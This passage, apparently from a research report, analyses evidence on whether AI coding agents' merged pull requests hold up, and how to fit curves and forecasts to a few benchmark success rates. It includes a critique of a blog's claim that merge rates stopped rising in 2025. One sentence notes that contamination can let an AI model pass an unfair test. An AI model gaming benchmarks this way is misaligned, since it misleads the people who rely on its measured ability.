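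Rahman and colleagues followed individual lines of code instead. They tracked about 649,000 lines from 2,794 merged requests until somebody changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025. With every request weighted equally, people had modified 24% of the lines from Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, 38% of those from Devin and 34.5% of those from humans. Within the same projects, agents' lines overall were modified at 0.83 times the rate of human lines (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93).

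When every line counted equally, which gave a few enormous pull requests more influence, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Survival is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a line can survive when nobody uses it, and people change good code when they add features. The results are evidence that projects don't quickly throw away agents' code, but they don't show that the code is better.

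Directly measuring how often merged pull requests cause bugs is harder. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged requests from agents with 2,275 from humans, using software that traces each bug fix back to the change that seems to have caused the bug. Agents' requests caused bugs about as often as human ones, or slightly less often. But in an earlier test of the software, only 39% of the changes it identified had caused a bug. An error rate that high could hide a real difference between agents and humans.

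The most direct test is to run the merged code and check whether it does what the pull request promised. *Merged, Not Measured* did this for 30 merged performance fixes and found that 18 delivered the improvement, 3 fell short of the claim, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Performance fixes are difficult, so the failure rate is probably lower for documentation or simple bug fixes.

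### When review changes along with the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's private records, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The records run from January 2024 to April 2026, a much longer period than AIDev's. In June 2025, the company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

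Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The share merged fell from 91% to 85%, while reverts fell slightly as a share of all requests. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature.

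But the company was no longer reviewing code in the same way:

- The share of requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.
- The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The 91% and 85% merge shares therefore reflect different review standards. If reviewers had kept their old standards, the share might have fallen further. He and colleagues make the same point and put more weight on what happened after merging, where they see no sudden drop in quality. That evidence is also incomplete. Reverts per developer rose by about 40%, and reverts fell as a share of pull requests only because the total number of pull requests rose faster. The records also don't cover service failures or how hard the new code will be to maintain.

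Review also seems to be changing in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI research projects up to June 2026. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and this share hardly changed over time. Review was less common for pull requests with stronger signs of automation.

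### How projects' rules affect the share

Projects have also begun to restrict what agents may submit. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that the compiler project LLVM bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval and asks contributors to label AI-assisted work. In February 2026, GitHub added settings for controlling access to pull requests, and in June it let projects limit how many pull requests an outside contributor may have open, according to *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026).

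Bans and limits on agents' pull requests can raise or lower the share that projects merge. If people ignore a ban, maintainers close the requests unread and the share falls. Requests that people hold back because of a rule never appear in the data, which can raise the share. Suppose agents would have made 1,000 requests and projects would have merged 700. A new limit discourages 200 requests, including 150 that projects would have rejected. Projects now merge 650 of the remaining 800, so the share rises from 70% to 81% even though the agents are the same.

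Rules that require people to disclose agent use let researchers find pull requests that AIDev's searches would have missed, while bans on agents give people a reason to remove signs that they used one. Few projects in the mid-2025 data had stated any rule on agents, so *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* could not test the rules' effect. A merge share from late 2026 would come from projects with more such rules, so anyone comparing it with the 71.5% would need to know which projects had adopted them and when.

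## How is a curve fitted to a few success rates?

Forecasts of how often agents will produce mergeable code are usually based on a handful of results. METR's maintainer study, for example, covers five AI models. To make a forecast, a researcher picks a type of curve, finds the version closest to the measured rates, and reads off its value at a later date. With so few results, the type of curve can affect the forecast as much as the results do.

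### Four curves

Let p(t) be the success rate of an AI model that comes out at time t, in years after some starting date.

| Curve | Formula | Unknown numbers | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | p(t) = c | 1 | AI models don't improve, and differences between them are chance |
| Step | p(t) = c₁ before date s, and c₂ from then on | 3 | One jump, with no progress before or after |
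| Straight line | p(t) = a + bt | 2 | The same gain in percentage points every year |
| Logistic | p(t) = L / (1 + exp(−(a + bt))) | 3, or 2 if the researcher sets L in advance | Slow progress, then fast, then slow again towards a ceiling L |

Researchers usually fit a curve by least squares. They choose the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the measured rates. METR (2026) fitted its straight lines this way.

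A curve with as many unknown numbers as there are results can often pass through all of them exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the curve is right. Even five results may be too few to show which curve is right. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* discusses an exponential curve that closely fitted five scores on GDPval, a benchmark that compares AI models' work with that of human experts. Almost any smooth curve that rises faster and faster would have fitted those scores too.

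The table leaves out exponential curves because a success rate can't exceed 100%. The exponential curve for GDPval was already at 87% and would have passed 100% within six weeks. A rising straight line also passes 100% eventually, so a logistic curve is the more natural choice for a long forecast.

### Log-odds

The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a success rate of 50%, and log-odds of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to about 73%, 88% and 95%, so each extra unit above 0 adds fewer percentage points than the one before.

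If the ceiling is 100%, we can rearrange the logistic formula to get

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt.

So the log-odds rise by b every year. If the ceiling L is below 1, ln(p / (L − p)) rises by b every year instead. This pattern is plausible for a benchmark with a few easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between. The success rate rises slowly while AI models solve only the easy tasks, faster as they begin to solve the large middle group, and slowly again when only the hardest are left.

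With a ceiling of 100%, the slope of the curve is b × p × (1 − p), which is 0.25b at a success rate of 50%, 0.21b at 30% or 70%, and 0.09b at 10% or 90%. Between 30% and 70%, the slope hardly changes and the curve stays within half a percentage point of a straight line, so results in that range can't show whether progress is linear or logistic. With a lower ceiling, the nearly straight part runs from 30% to 70% of the ceiling, which is about 20% to 48% if the ceiling is 68%.

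Near the ceiling, a benchmark score flattens even if the log-odds keep rising at the same rate, because few unsolved tasks are left. Logistic scores therefore don't by themselves show that AI itself is improving more slowly, contrary to what the essay on exponential curves argues.

### A worked example

Suppose one AI model succeeds on 20% of tasks in year 0 and another on 35% in year 1.

A **straight line** rises 15 percentage points a year, so it gives 20 + 3 × 15 = 65% in year 3 and 20 + 5 × 15 = 95% in year 5.

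**Logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.** The log-odds are ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.386 in year 0 and ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.619 in year 1, so they rise by 0.767 a year. In year 3 they are −1.386 + 3 × 0.767 = 0.915, which gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.915)) = 71%.

In year 5 they are 2.45, which gives 92%.

**Logistic curve with a ceiling of 68%.** We now use ln(p / (0.68 − p)). This is ln(0.20 / 0.48) = −0.875 in year 0 and ln(0.35 / 0.33) = 0.059 in year 1, a rise of 0.934 a year. In year 3 it is −0.875 + 3 × 0.934 = 1.927, which gives

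p = 0.68 / (1 + exp(−1.927)) = 59%.

In year 5 it is 3.80, which gives 67%.

**Step.** If the rise from 20% to 35% was a single jump, the forecast is 35% for every later year.

| Curve | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 50% | 65% | 95% |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 54% | 71% | 92% |
| Logistic, ceiling 68% | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Step | 35% | 35% | 35% |

All four curves fit the two results perfectly. A third result in year 2 would probably rule out the step curve, but the other three forecasts for that year are only 4 points apart. With 95 tasks, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the new result would be little help in choosing among those three. By year 5 they are up to 28 points apart.

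### Why early results barely constrain the ceiling

Three results are just enough to estimate the ceiling from the data, since the logistic curve has three unknown numbers. If the third AI model scores 50% in year 2, the only logistic curve through all three points has a ceiling of 70%. We can check this by calculating p / (0.70 − p) for each year's success rate p, which gives 0.4, 1 and 2.5. Each value is 2.5 times the previous one, and on a logistic curve this ratio grows by the same factor every year.

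Chance could easily have made the third AI model's score 5 points lower or higher. With a score of 45%, the estimated ceiling would fall to 51%, and with 55% it would rise to 119%, which is impossible for a success rate.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why this happens with S-shaped curves in general. Early on, the curve is far below its ceiling and grows almost exponentially, so the data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but very little about what will slow it. A higher ceiling with a later midpoint (the date when the curve is halfway to its ceiling) produces nearly the same early results. In our example, the curve with a ceiling of 68% reaches its midpoint after 0.9 years, and the one with a ceiling of 100% after 1.8 years.

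In simulations, estimates of a curve's ceiling are unreliable unless the points extend close to it. The blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) used 16 points from a known curve with a ceiling of 1 and added random errors of about 0.05. When the points stopped at or before the midpoint, the software couldn't find a best fit. When they extended to 88% of the ceiling, the estimated ceiling still ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 across repeated trials. At 95%, it ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. Adding more points over the same stretch of the curve narrowed the range, but didn't help when the stretch ended too early.

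Modis (2007) is more optimistic in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*. Drawing on a study of 40,000 simulated fits, he reports that if the data cover half the curve and each point is accurate to about 10%, the estimated ceiling is accurate to within 20% with 95% confidence. But success rates usually have errors larger than 10%. A rate of 20% on 95 tasks has a standard error of 4 percentage points, a fifth of its value. Modis's result also assumes that the process is logistic.

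That assumption matters because two processes can look the same at first and then diverge. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in populations with different mixes of immunity and incubation times. The case counts were indistinguishable for 18 days and then separated widely. Similarly, if coding agents' early successes are mostly small bug fixes, those results may be a poor guide to how quickly the agents will learn to make changes that depend on a project's design.

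Fits also tend to underestimate the ceiling. Modis warns that fitting software has this bias. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates tend to put the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. They advise treating such a ceiling as a lower bound unless there is reason to think that growth will slow soon after it begins.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. The curve's midpoint was June 6, 2025, about five months before the release of the newest AI model in their data. They presented this as a sign that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, but said that continued exponential growth was also plausible. *The Sigmoids Won't Save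 You* cites the fit as an example of forecasting a slowdown too early, because the next AI model released didn't follow the predicted flattening.

### What sets the ceiling?

Forecasters can't estimate the ceiling from early results, so they often set it in advance. The obvious choice for a success rate is 100%, but faulty tasks or inconsistent reviewers can keep even an excellent agent below that.

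When automated tests grade the patches, the ceiling on the success rate depends mainly on how many tasks have tests that reject correct patches. If no agent could pass the roughly 82 flawed tasks implied by OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, the ceiling would be 84%. Brand and Denain's lower estimate, that 5–10% of tasks are faulty, would put the ceiling at 90–95%.

Models have since exceeded both ceilings. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had judged almost impossible, and Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.0%. A ceiling of 84% would therefore have been at least 13 points too low. Contamination is one way an AI model can pass an unfair test.

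With maintainer review, disagreement between reviewers limits the merge rate. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the golden patches, so 68% is a natural ceiling for the raw merge rate. Fitting a logistic curve with that ceiling gives the same forecast as dividing every merge rate by 68% and fitting a curve with a ceiling of 100%. Fitting raw merge rates with a ceiling of 100% would be a mistake because it assumes that reviewers will eventually accept everything.

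The 68% is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 54% to 82%. In our example, using the ends of that interval as the maximum gives forecasts of 54% and 78% for year 5. An agent could also exceed 68% by anticipating reviewers' objections, since golden patches are good enough to merge but not perfect.

### Choices that change the fit

Most forecasters plot success rates against release date, but some use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the AI model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. Release date reflects both growing compute and better training methods, though it doesn't cause anything by itself. Companies publish release dates but no longer disclose the training compute of most leading models.

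If compute grows at a steady exponential rate, its logarithm rises in a straight line over time, so a logistic curve gives the same forecast whether it is fitted against time or the logarithm of compute. The forecasts differ when spending speeds up or slows down, or when AI models improve without more compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the relationship between compute and scores shifted from one period to the next. On an older set of six benchmarks, scores had levelled off by the third period, and extra compute brought little or no gain on any of them except MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Using compute to forecast a date also requires forecasting how fast compute will grow.

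A curve fitted to all AI models forecasts how a typical new model will perform, while a curve fitted only to models that set a new record forecasts how the best available model will perform. The choice of models can change the result considerably, as it did when METR left GPT-5 out of its trend lines.

Using only record-setting AI models introduces bias because an AI model is more likely to set a record if it got lucky on the test, and its lucky score then keeps slightly better AI models out of the data. More frequent releases can also make progress look faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore repeats its analysis with four versions of the data: record-setters, main numbered releases from three companies, the best score available on each day, and straight lines drawn between records. Its main conclusions were the same in all four.

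**Weighting.** An unweighted fit gives a success rate measured on 95 tasks as much influence as one measured on 500. At a success rate of 30%, the standard errors are about 4.7 and 2.0 percentage points, respectively. If sampling were the only source of error, each result should be weighted by one divided by the square of its standard error, so the larger sample would count about five times as much.

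But AI models also differ from the trend for real reasons, such as how much coding practice they had in training. Suppose these differences are typically 8 points. The combined squared error is then 8² + 4.7² = 86 for the small sample and 8² + 2.0² = 68 for the large one, so the large one should count only about 1.3 times as much. When AI models differ a lot from the trend, testing more models improves the fit more than testing each on more tasks.

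Scores on the same tasks tend to be too high or too low together. In our example, if both results are off by 5 points in the same direction, the straight-line forecast for year 3 is also off by only 5 points, because the slope is still right. If one is 5 points too low and the other 5 points too high, the forecast could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Using the same tasks therefore makes trends more reliable, but testing more AI models on them won't correct an error in the overall level.

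Repeated attempts at the same task also add less information than independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed results from 26 AI models on 228 software tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. When a model attempted the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, with success probabilities that depended only on the model and the length of the task, the figure would have been about 60%. A fit that treats every attempt as independent will therefore give an error range that is too narrow.

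### Testing curves on results they weren't fitted to

A curve with more parameters can fit the existing data more closely but may predict new results less accurately. Researchers can check its predictions with leave-one-out cross-validation. They remove one AI model, fit the curve to the others, predict that model's success rate and record the error, then repeat this for every AI model.

Suppose three AI models score 20%, 35% and 45% in years 0, 1 and 2:

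| AI model left out | Constant predicts | Error | Line predicts | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 0 (20%) | 40% | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| Year 1 (35%) | 32.5% | 2.5 | 32.5% | 2.5 |
| Year 2 (45%) | 27.5% | 17.5 | 50% | 5 |

The average squared error is 237.5 for the constant and 18.75 for the line, so the line does much better here.

However, only the last row of the table is a forecast, because the other rows use later AI models to predict an earlier one. Epoch AI avoids this by fitting each curve to the early results, testing it on later ones, and then adding one more result and repeating the process. It compared eight curves on four measures of AI capability. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for AI models that reason at length before answering and one for the rest. Several other curves predicted about equally well, so Epoch AI couldn't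 determine a precise growth rate. It also checked whether dropping a single result would change which curve predicted best.

Similar tasks can make cross-validation results look better than they should. If a researcher leaves out only one of two nearly identical tasks, they test the curve on a task almost the same as one they fitted it to. Nguyen and Fithian divided their tasks into 79 families and always left out whole families.

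When the outcome is a single success or failure, researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where 1 means success and 0 means failure. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a curve gives every patch a 70% chance of being merged, and maintainers merge 6 out of 10. The Brier score is

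(6 × (1 − 0.7)² + 4 × (0 − 0.7)²) / 10 = (0.54 + 1.96) / 10 = 0.25.

A curve that predicted 60% would score

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24.

Missing the true success rate by 10 percentage points raises the Brier score by only 0.01, because most of the score comes from not knowing which patches will succeed. Two curves with almost equal Brier scores can therefore make quite different forecasts. With only a few AI models, such a small difference in score can also be due to chance, which matters for the dispute over whether METR's five merge rates rose at all during 2025.

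### Using other benchmarks to predict one

Pooling results from many benchmarks is one way around the shortage of data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope k, and assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (C − D))).

An AI model scores 50% on a benchmark when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting all the scores together puts AI models on a common scale, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The capability of the best AI models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the size of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

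To forecast one benchmark, a researcher extends the capability trend and puts the result into the formula. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 3 and the best AI model scores 50%. After a year, capability has risen by 0.55, so the forecast is 1 / (1 + exp(−3 × 0.55)) = 84%. The range of growth rates, 0.45 to 0.67, gives forecasts of 79% to 88%.

That range is too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the benchmark's slope and difficulty. The difficulty of a new benchmark is especially hard to estimate, since most early scores are close to zero. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their figures for the newest benchmarks are probably too high.

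A single capability number also can't show that a model is better at some kinds of task than others. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's score and underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic may have concentrated more on coding than Google did. If so, a coding forecast should depend on which company's models it covers.

Pimpale and colleagues tested whether an intermediate step of this kind improves forecasts. They tried two general measures of ability: a pooled score that captures as much of the variation across benchmarks as possible, and an Elo rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. They fitted a straight line from release date or compute to each measure, then a logistic curve from that measure to a benchmark score. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when they used earlier results to predict later ones for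 record-setting AI models.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Pooled benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Pooling cut the error by about a third for forecasts from release date. An intermediate step doesn't always help, though, since going from compute through Elo ratings made the error much larger. The test used 38 AI models and six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, none of which involved coding agents. Some test periods were only two months long, so the errors could be much larger for forecasts several years ahead.

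### The trend and the next AI model

A fitted line is uncertain because a different set of AI models would have produced a somewhat different line. The range for the line is called a confidence interval. A forecast for one AI model is more uncertain, because that model may be better or worse than the trend. The wider range for a new result is called a prediction interval.

For a straight line, the two standard errors are

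line: s × √(1/n + (t − m)² / S)

next AI model: s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − m)² / S),

where s is the typical distance of AI models from the line, n is the number of AI models, m is their average release date, and S is the sum of the squared distances of their release dates from m. The extra 1 in the second formula accounts for how far the new AI model may fall from the line.

Take five AI models that came out at half-year intervals from year 0 to year 2, with a typical distance of 6 points from the line. Here m is 1 and S is 2.5. For year 3, the standard errors are

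line: 6 × √(0.2 + 4/2.5) = 8.0 points

next AI model: 6 × √(1 + 0.2 + 4/2.5) = 10.0 points.

With five results, a 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors either way instead of the usual two. The line is therefore uncertain by about 26 points in each direction, and the next AI model's score by about 32. With 50 AI models spread evenly over the same two years, the uncertainty would fall to about 6 points for the line, but only to about 13 for the next AI model's score.

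Both intervals assume that progress is linear. If it is logistic, or if a new training method changes the pace, the error can exceed both intervals. METR's intervals for its trends account for less uncertainty than either formula because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of AI models.

The uncertainty around a forecast date usually extends further late than early. Suppose a success rate has 20 points left to gain and rises by 10 points a year, give or take 5. The gain takes two years at the central rate, 16 months at 15 points a year, and four years at 5 points a year. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For agents with a simple harness and little tuning, their central estimate was January 2028. They set the curve's ceiling at 100% in both cases.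 If faulty tasks had limited scores to 90%, the curve would have approached 90% without reaching it.

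## Did merge rates stop rising in 2025?

In March 2026, the blog Entropic Thoughts argued that AI models had not become better at programming for over a year. It based this on the five merge rates from METR's maintainer study. METR had drawn a gently rising line through them, but the blog's author saw one step up towards the end of 2024 and no improvement after that.

The author compared the two curves by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each AI model's merge rate from the other four, and added a constant as a third option:

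| Curve | Score (lower is better) | Typical error (square root of the score) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising line | 0.0129 | 11.4 percentage points |
| Step | 0.0117 | 10.8 percentage points |
| Constant | 0.0100 | 10.0 percentage points |

Both curves that stay flat through 2025 fit the data better than the rising line. The author concluded that merge rates did not rise during 2025, and therefore that programming ability did not improve.

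METR's data suggest that maintainers accepted more patches from the 2025 AI models than from the one released in mid-2024. But the four 2025 models came out within seven months of each other, and the data are too noisy to show whether merge rates rose or leveled off over those months.

### The scores come from five averages

The Brier scores in Entropic Thoughts are near 0.01, so the author must have compared each curve with the five average merge rates, which makes each score the mean of just five squared errors. Brier scores usually measure forecasts of single yes-or-no outcomes, which here would be the hundreds of decisions METR's maintainers made. On those decisions, even a forecaster who knew that maintainers would accept exactly 22% of patches would score 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17.

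The line's score is 0.0029 worse than the constant's. Over five AI models, that adds up to 0.0145, so a single miss of about 12 percentage points (0.12² ≈ 0.0145) would account for the entire difference.

The line could easily miss by that much on the earliest AI model, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024. To predict its merge rate, the author had to fit a line to the four AI models released between February and September 2025, then extend it eight months back from the first of them. A small error in the slope becomes a large error over that distance. If the true trend is perfectly straight and each rate has a sampling error of 4.7 points, the formula for predicting one new AI model gives a typical miss of

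4.7 × √(1 + 1/4 + 1.00²/0.20) = 11.8 points.

Here 1.00 is the distance in years from the June 2024 release to the average date of the other four, and 0.20 is the sum of the squared distances of those four dates from their average. The constant avoids this problem because it has no slope to estimate.

Leaving out Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaves no data for estimating the step curve's lower level, because no other AI model in the study came out before the supposed step. Entropic Thoughts doesn't explain what the step curve predicted in that case.

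The author also chose the step after looking at all five results. Cross-validation is meant to test a curve on data that wasn't used to choose it, but every AI model the author left out had already influenced the choice of a step and its date. This gives the step an unfair advantage over the line. A fairer test would be to fix the shape in advance and apply it to new AI models.

A logistic curve might also have done better than Entropic Thoughts assumed when it dismissed the curve as almost straight at these success rates. The curve is almost straight between 30% and 70%, but METR's raw merge rates average only about 22%, where it bends more and would make a different prediction for the earliest AI model.

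A line always fits the data used for the fit at least as well as a constant does, but it can be worse at predicting the merge rate of an AI model left out of the fit. Some readers were suspicious of the constant beating the line because they expected the line's advantage to hold there too.

### A constant can win even if the true trend rises

We can calculate how often a constant should be expected to do well. Suppose the true merge rates lie on a straight line that rises by b a year, and the measured rates scatter around it independently with a standard deviation of σ. With the release dates of METR's five AI models, the average leave-one-out scores are

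line: 2.4 × σ²

constant: 1.25 × σ² + 0.31 × b².

The line has a larger penalty for noise than the constant because its slope has to be estimated. About half of the line's noise penalty comes from predicting the earliest AI model. The constant has an extra penalty for leaving out the trend, but this is small unless the trend is steep.

The table shows average scores for two amounts of scatter. The first, 4.7 points, is sampling error alone. The second, 7.3 points, makes the line's average score roughly match the one Entropic Thoughts reported. Scatter would be this large if the AI models' true merge rates also differed from the trend by about 5.6 points.

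| True rise per year | Line, scatter 4.7 | Constant, scatter 4.7 | Line, scatter 7.3 | Constant, scatter 7.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 0.0053 | 0.0028 | 0.0128 | 0.0067 |
| 5 points | 0.0053 | 0.0035 | 0.0128 | 0.0074 |
| 10 points | 0.0053 | 0.0059 | 0.0128 | 0.0098 |
| 15 points | 0.0053 | 0.0098 | 0.0128 | 0.0137 |

With sampling error alone, the constant does better on average whenever the true rise is below about 9 points a year. With the larger scatter, that threshold increases to about 14 points a year.

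With a true rise of 10 points a year and the larger scatter, the scores are 0.0128 and 0.0098, almost the same as the 0.0129 and 0.0100 that Entropic Thoughts found. So that result is unsurprising even if merge rates were rising quickly. The match doesn't show that they rose by 10 points a year, because the scores from any single set of five AI models can be far from the average.

### What could five AI models reveal?

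A more direct approach is to estimate the yearly rise and its standard error. For a straight line, the standard error of the slope is

σ / √S,

where S is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from their average. For all five AI models, S is 1.00, so a sampling error of 4.7 points per rate gives a standard error of 4.7 points a year. For the four released in 2025, S is only 0.20, and the standard error is 10.5 points a year.

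METR shows each AI model's merge rate only in charts, but the published averages imply that the raw rate rose by about 12.5 percentage points a year across the five models (95% interval roughly 3 to 22). If the true rate had been constant, sampling error would produce a slope at least this far from zero less than 1% of the time.

The cross-validation test is too weak to rule out a rise in merge rates during 2025. The constant model predicted merge rates better than both the linear and step models, so by the same reasoning there was no improvement in late 2024 either. But the published averages point to a clear rise between the 2024 AI model and the later ones.

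A step in late 2024 followed by a plateau could still produce the same overall slope across all five AI models as steady progress, because most of the evidence for a rise in merge rates comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much older than the others.

Only the results from the four later AI models can distinguish between these possibilities, and their slope is very uncertain. Even if the best-fit line through them were flat, the 95% interval for the slope would run from about −21 to +21 points a year, so both no change and a rise of 20 points a year would fit.

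The test pass rate of the same four AI models rose by about 20 points a year. If the raw merge rate had risen equally fast, a study of this size would have found a statistically significant rise only about half the time. It would have had an 80% chance of finding one only if the true rise were at least about 29 points a year, or 17 points between February and September.

These calculations assume that the errors in the merge rates are independent. But all the AI models had the same tasks and the same four reviewers, so some of the error is shared, and shared error has little effect on the slope. If half the variance of each error were shared, the standard error of the 2025 slope would fall from 10.5 to 7.4 points a year.

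Real differences between AI models would increase the uncertainty. With a scatter of 7.3 points, the standard error for 2025 would be about 16 points a year.

METR's other main test, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, has a similar problem. The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* reports that the trend is visible over several years but not over shorter periods. For example, the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and the post describes it as obviously more capable.

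### Finding no trend and showing that there is none

If a study finds no significant rise, merge rates may have stayed flat or risen by too little for the study to detect. To show that they stopped rising, a researcher would have to choose the smallest rise that would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the rise lies below it.

Suppose a rise of less than 5 points a year doesn't matter. With the same four release dates, a flat result would rule out a larger rise only if its interval extended no more than 5 points either way. At merge rates near 30%, that would take about 1,600 tasks per AI model, even if sampling were the only source of error. METR had 95, and SWE-bench Verified has 500. Testing more AI models over a longer period would be more practical.

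In the newsletter Entropic Thoughts' *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026), the author describes themselves as a pessimist about data. If something looks only slightly like a positive trend, they write, "I'm going to call it no trend."

This can be a sensible rule for deciding whether to believe a company's claims of progress. But under it, a lack of convincing evidence for a rise is only a reason to withhold judgement. It doesn't justify forecasting a flat merge rate, and a manager who planned around a flat rate would be relying on an assumption that has barely been tested.

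The phrase "for over a year" also goes beyond the data. The blog post appeared in March 2026, 13 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, but the data cover only the first seven of those months.

### Does the choice of AI models explain the plateau?

Other replies to Entropic Thoughts concern the five AI models. Three are versions of Claude Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and the other two, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, were their companies' flagships. A change from one release to the next may therefore reflect a difference in size or company as well as progress over time. A series of only flagships, or only versions of Sonnet, would be easier to interpret.

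GPT-5 has a particularly large effect. We can estimate its merge rate from METR's averages. The normalised gap between test pass rate and merge rate is 24.2 points for all five AI models and 20.6 points without GPT-5, so GPT-5's own gap is

5 × 24.2 − 4 × 20.6 = 38.6 points.

GPT-5 passed the tests on about 64% of the tasks. Subtracting 38.6 percentage points gives a normalised merge rate of about 26%, or 17% before normalisation. The other four models average about 23% before normalisation, even though three of them are older than GPT-5. GPT-5's weak code quality helps explain the difference.

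Without GPT-5, the same kind of calculation gives a rise in the raw merge rate of about 17 points a year instead of 12.5. But most of this rise again comes from the gap between the 2024 AI model and the rest. Only three AI models from 2025 remain, and the standard error of their slope is about 11 points a year, so removing GPT-5 doesn't show whether merge rates stopped rising in 2025.

One good reason to leave GPT-5 out is that METR's alternative analysis includes only AI models that were state of the art on the benchmark when they came out. But removing it because it lowers the end of the trend is the same mistake as choosing a step after seeing the plot. It is safest to report the results with and without GPT-5, much as Epoch AI repeats its analyses with several selections of AI models.

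A flat merge rate also wouldn't prove that models had stopped improving. Suppose one AI model's patch has three serious flaws and its successor's has one. The successor is better, but a maintainer would reject both patches. This kind of progress doesn't show up in the merge rate until the last serious flaw is gone. Much of Claude Opus 4's improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet was of this kind.

METR's more lenient standard, which accepts patches rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, captures some of this partial progress. By that standard, the raw success rate rose by about 16 points a year across all five AI models, compared with 12.5 for merge decisions. Again, the published averages don't show how much of the rise happened within 2025.

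The study also kept the harness fixed. Programmers may have found agents more useful during 2025 because tools such as Claude Code improved, and METR's merge rates would not reflect that. This doesn't contradict the claim in Entropic Thoughts, which was about the AI models themselves, but it could explain why users' impressions of steady progress differed from the plot.

### What can evidence from 2026 add?

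Entropic Thoughts acknowledges in a postscript that AI models may have improved again after Claude Sonnet 4.5, as some people claimed, but says nobody had measured merge rates for the newer models as carefully as for earlier ones. It adds that people made similar claims throughout 2025, so they may be wrong again.

In January, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, said he felt that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed a line in November 2025 that made many harder coding problems solvable. In February, Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thought that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December 2025 and basically had since. Neither statement is a measurement, but if Karpathy was right, merge rates could have plateaued up to September 2025, because the large improvement would have come after the newest AI model in METR's data.

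METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also suggests that agents became more useful. Experienced open-source developers had worked more slowly with early-2025 AI models, but newer models seemed to speed them up. METR considers its trial method to have become unreliable, because some developers declined to take part or left out some of their work. It thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data show. However, the comparison measures time saved rather than mergeability on the first attempt, and it doesn't show when the improvement occurred.

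Evidence from GitHub seems at first to support the sceptics. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied what happened when developers switched to newer Claude models in 2026. Across five upgrades, 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests, the share merged within seven days changed by −0.9 percentage points (95% interval −1.9 to +0.2). Weekly merged pull requests per developer didn't rise significantly either.

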